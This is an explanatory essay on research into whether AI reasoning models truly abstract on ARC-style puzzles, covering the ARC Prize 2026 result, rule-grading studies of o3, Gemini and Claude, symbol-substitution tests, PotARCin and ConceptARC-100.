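The ARC Prize competition finally had a grand prize winner in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with a score of 91.25% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. Three other teams also passed 85%, while the previous year's best score was 24.03%. These puzzles were harder than the ones o3-preview took, and Chen's system ran offline within the competition's computing limits.

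2026 was the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest, so under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the grand prize would have gone to the top score even if it was below 85%. Chen's score would have met that old threshold anyway.

The news reports don't make clear how Chen's system works. Faisal credits the year's overall progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during testing, but doesn't say Chen used either. The 2025 winning team, NVARC, used methods that Mitchell had found disappointing in 2024. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the team trained its system on large amounts of artificially generated puzzle data and continued training it during the test. If Chen did the same, his result would answer Mitchell's objection about computation but not the one about training. The winning solutions are open source, so other researchers can check how his system works and run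 it on altered puzzles, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with o3-preview.

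## Tests of whether reasoning models use the intended concepts

Mitchell's group has run several of the tests she called for in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* In the first, which appeared in October 2025, Beger and colleagues had three reasoning models state the rule behind each puzzle as well as produce the answer grid. One of the models was the released o3, not o3-preview. They have since revised the paper and changed its title from *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*.

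The new title uses a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is how well someone does on a test, and competence, which is the underlying ability the test tries to measure. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use students to show how the two can differ. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a student who knows the material may fail because of nerves. They complain that researchers who study language models look almost only for the first kind of error, where good performance is mistaken for competence.

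### ConceptARC and the grading of rules

The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a benchmark in ARC's format that Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) described in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*. They chose 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and wrote ten puzzles for each, with three test grids per puzzle, making 480 test items. The puzzles are simpler than ARC's but vary a good deal within a concept. In one sameness puzzle the solver must keep only objects with the same shape, in another only lines with the same orientation, and in a third the solver must decide whether the two halves of a grid match. In 2023, people given three tries solved between 83% and 97% of the items for each concept, while GPT-4 got no more than 33% on any concept.

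Beger and colleagues gave the items to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, once as digits and once as images, with a single try each. For comparison they used first-try answers from the 2023 participants, who had seen pictures and had described their rule only after solving an item. The researchers then sorted the rules into three classes:

- intended: the rule fits the examples and uses the designer's concept;
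- unintended: the rule fits the examples but relies on some other pattern;
- incorrect: the rule does not fit the examples.

One researcher graded each rule and a second reviewed the grade. When four of the researchers independently graded the same 192 rules, any two agreed about 85% of the time.

A model may not have used its stated rule to find its answer, so the team checked whether the rule at least described the grid the model produced. It did in over 90% of cases in every setting they examined. The rules were therefore connected to the answers, although a model could still have written its rule after producing the grid.

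### One puzzle and four rules

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid and leave the rest alone. The four kinds of solver described it differently:

- A person wrote "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only", which is the intended rule.
- Claude's rule was to remove "the topmost and bottommost colored regions", also intended.
- Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that encodes their colour, and removed the first two. This happens to fit every example, so it counts as unintended. It gave the wrong answer on the test grid.
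- o3 removed all the smallest objects, which does not fit the examples and is therefore incorrect.

An unintended rule can also produce the right grid. In another puzzle, the solver must pick the middle colour in a row. Claude's rule was to take the least frequent values, sort them and return the second smallest. In a row coded 2, 5, 8, both rules give 5. If the row were 5, 2, 8, the intended rule would give 2, but Claude's would still give 5.

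*Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, a poster by Beger, Fu and colleagues, shows that o3 solved a top-and-bottom puzzle with an incorrect rule. It deleted every region that touched the edge of the grid, but that rule fails on two of the puzzle's own examples.

Each classification is based on a single answer. When the team ran 48 items three times, each model's overall rates stayed stable, but its rule fell into the same class in all three runs on only about 55% of items.

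### Right answers from unintended rules

With text input, o3 solved 77% of the items, and 76% when it could also run Python code. People solved 73%. The table shows the rules behind correct answers only, for models with Python tools.

| Solver | Items solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Could not be graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
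| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. However, another 19% of people's correct answers came with no rule or one too unclear to grade, which weakens the comparison. Excluding those answers raises the human figure to 9%, while counting them all as faulty raises it to 26%, almost the same as o3's. It is unlikely that all of them were faulty, since people who solve a puzzle and explain it badly have often understood it, but the true gap could be smaller than 20 percentage points.

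Some unintended rules used the colour codes, as Gemini's did. Others used a feature that happened to correlate with the right answer. In puzzles about stacked shapes, for example, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the least of its bounding box. Models relied on unintended rules most in this group of puzzles, where 71% of the text-based rules that fitted the examples missed the intended concept.

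Stephen Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on education and technology, objected that a few examples never determine a single rule, so the test asks solvers to guess the designers' intent. Beger and colleagues accept part of this and do not call unintended rules wrong. In their data, o3 got the test grid right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted all the examples. The designers' rule defines the right answer, so these results do not refute Downes. They do show that o3's unintended rules often led to answers that the designers, and most people, would reject.

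A fairer comparison would give people the digits too. They might also start sorting the numbers, but nobody has tested this. The difference in format also weakens another of the team's findings, that people's rules more often mention objects and shapes while models' rules mention cells, rows and values. Anyone describing a table of digits would probably use those last three terms. Beger and colleagues reply that they are questioning an inference from ARC scores to human-like abstraction, and those scores came from models reading digits. This answers claims about o3's score well, but it doesn't settle how much of the difference between people and models comes from the format.

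### Images, grid size and failures of perception

With images, by contrast, the models' scores understated how often they had found the intended concept, because they often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place. With Python tools, o3 solved 29% of the items but stated the intended rule for 40%; without tools, it solved under 6%. The gap was larger for Gemini, which solved 5.8% of the items and stated the intended rule for 23.5%.

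*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) supports this with a different method. A model described each image separately in words, and then a model worked out the rule from the descriptions alone. The paper compared this with the usual procedure on three sets of ARC-like puzzles, and attributed to perception about 80% of the failures of models that read images.

When Bober-Irizar enlarged the puzzles he gave o1-mini, he found that reading a grid as text can cause similar trouble. He also examined o3-preview's answers to the 400 public evaluation puzzles, 366 of which it had solved, and sorted the puzzles by the total number of cells in their example grids. Earlier models did badly above about 512 cells, while o3-preview's performance didn't drop until perhaps 4,096. Most ARC puzzles have around 1,000 cells.

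o3-preview beat the average H-ARC participant on small puzzles and did worse on the largest. Size made little difference to people, which suggests that larger puzzles don't simply have harder rules. In several of its failures, o3-preview "clearly 'had the right idea'" but skipped a row or returned a grid of the wrong size.

The pattern is only suggestive, because it rests on 34 failures. If it holds, some of o3-preview's mistakes were not failures of abstraction. It also explains why Bober-Irizar suspected that part of o3's gain came from handling longer strings of digits. Once a model can handle puzzles of 1,000 cells, it can attempt most of the test.

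### Replacing the digits with symbols

After seeing so many rules based on colour codes, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit in the puzzles with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, and changed nothing else. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each version of the public evaluation sets, at medium reasoning effort.

| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
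| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The team concluded that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the digits during training and that its usual score overstates how well it does on an unfamiliar version of the test. They call the experiment preliminary. The cause of the drop of about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 is unclear. The model may have lost numerical shortcuts, or it may just have had less practice at reading grids made of punctuation marks.

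The same ambiguity arose with the letter puzzles that Martha Lewis and Mitchell changed to use made-up alphabets. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the changed puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. GPT-5.2 also kept most of its ability when the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles used symbols, still scoring slightly above the 60.2% that people average on the same puzzles with two attempts.

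### PotARCin: five uses of one rule

Someone who has understood a rule can usually do more with it than fill in one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, turned this idea into a test. The name refers to "Potemkin understanding", a term from Marina Mancoridis and colleagues for models that answer a benchmark's questions about a concept correctly but fail closely related ones. For each puzzle, a model sees the usual examples and has to use the rule in five ways, each in a fresh conversation:

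- definition: write a Python program that carries out the rule;
- classification: say which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule, with no mistakes;
- generation: make up a new pair that follows it;
- editing: repair a pair that breaks the rule;
- inversion: start from an output grid and find an input that would produce it.

The main experiment used the 400 public training puzzles, which were probably in the models' training data. The team also wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, which they judged somewhat harder than those in ARC-AGI-1. "Expected" in the table is the share of puzzles on which a model would pass all five tests if its success on each test were unrelated to its success on the others.

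| Model | Usual ARC test | All five uses | Expected | P-ARC, usual test | P-ARC, all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17% | 2% |

Some of the fall from 63–89% to 21–58% is expected, because passing all five tests is harder than passing one. A model with an 80% chance on each of five unrelated tests would pass all of them only 33% of the time. Every model did better than the rate expected for unrelated tests, since a puzzle that is easy in one form tends to be easy in the others.

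Beger, Yi and Mitchell tried to measure what the variety of uses adds. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tests and tested it again. Trying each of the five uses once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while trying a single use five times did so in 20.2%. Variety therefore added about five percentage points, and repeating one kind of test would have exposed most of the failures. When given ten new versions of the five tests, GPT-5.4 failed at least one version for 15 of the 20 puzzles, so it was unreliable even on puzzles it seemed to have mastered.

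The paper claims that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. By its counts, models that had written a correct program still got about 9% of their other answers wrong on the training puzzles and 24% on the new puzzles in P-ARC. The paper also compared the programs with these wrong answers and found that they agreed only 21% of the time on the training puzzles and 17% on P-ARC. A correct program should disagree with a wrong answer, so the inconsistency is real but much smaller than the 21% suggests. Each test also began a new conversation, so the models couldn't look back at their programs and in some cases may have worked out a different rule the second time.

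The scores are hard to compare with human ability because the team generally used low reasoning effort to save money, and because no group of people has taken the five tests. Effort matters, since Claude's result on all five uses dropped from 38% to 22% without its thinking budget. For P-ARC, the team kept a puzzle if at least one colleague other than its author could solve it in the usual way, often after two or three had tried. Many people who could do that could not write a Python program for the rule, and writing the program was also the hardest of the five uses for the models. The 1–8% on new puzzles is therefore a low score on a demanding test, and there is no evidence yet that ordinary people would do better.

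### ConceptARC-100: ten grids per rule

A puzzle with one test grid can't show whether a solver's rule is reliable or just happened to work. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), released in November, used ten test grids per puzzle. Its program builds each puzzle from a layout of objects, a way of selecting some of them and an operation to perform on the selection, such as recolouring whatever lies inside a rectangle. In 2023, Mitchell and her co-authors had doubted that varied puzzles about a concept could be generated automatically without a system that understood the concept. This program has concept-specific constraints written into it, and an independent annotator who saw the puzzles without labels named the intended concept 97% of the time.

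The resulting set, ConceptARC-100, has 100 new puzzles for each of the 16 concepts. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, and the best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one of a puzzle's ten grids on 93% of puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. If it had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of puzzles, so it did have dependable rules for some of them. On many others, it either had a rule that worked only for certain grids or misapplied a good one, and accuracy alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

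The models that read text averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new set. The original puzzles have been online since 2023, so familiarity may have helped, but the new ones may also be harder.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models, as Mitchell had wanted. They recorded Qwen's internal state, the list of numbers it computes at each layer, just after it had read a puzzle's three examples. They then measured how often two puzzles that share a property have more similar states than two that do not. Chance would give 50%. In the middle layers, the figure was 73% for puzzles that share an operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, and 65% for those that share a ConceptARC concept. When they compared only puzzles that look alike, the figure for operations was still 72%, so visual similarity explains little of it.

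Mondorf and colleagues conclude that models form stable abstractions of operations, which carry over between quite different puzzles. This is the best evidence so far that such models contain something more general than pixel patterns. But the link to behaviour is correlational, as they acknowledge, because nobody has altered the models' internal states to see whether the answers change. They also recorded those states before the model had written any of its chain of thought, and much of the work of finding a rule may happen while it writes.

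### Whether abstraction has to be human-like

Qwen's states group puzzles by what happens to the objects more than by the concepts that Mitchell's group chose. Millière and Rathkopf would not count that against Qwen. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a strategy unlike ours cannot be general. They argue that a network that adds numbers by an unfamiliar method is still competent at addition if the method works on new numbers. Memorising a table of sums is not competence, because it fails on any sum outside the table.

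A recent result in mathematics strengthens this objection. On the Quanta podcast in 2026, Steven Strogatz mentioned to Mitchell an AI system that had solved an open problem by combining two areas of mathematics. Whether such a solution is valid doesn't depend on whether the system's concepts resemble a mathematician's.

The objection also exposes a problem with the rule grading. Beger and colleagues list as unintended a rule Gemini gave for a puzzle about inside and outside, which checks whether an empty area connects to the border of the grid. No ordinary person would explain "outside" that way, but the rule is a sound general test of whether a region lies outside a closed shape. By contrast, Gemini's rule of sorting shapes by colour code fails when the colours change. The 27% for o3 includes both kinds of rule, so it measures distance from human concepts better than it measures lack of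 generality.

Beger and colleagues agree that unfamiliar reasoning can be an advantage in science, and want human-like concepts mainly where people have to work with a system and follow its explanations. Repeated tests on new grids are a better measure of generality, because they don't depend on how anyone would describe the rule. Qwen's results on these tests are still poor. On 70% of the puzzles in ConceptARC-100, it solved some of the ten grids and failed others.
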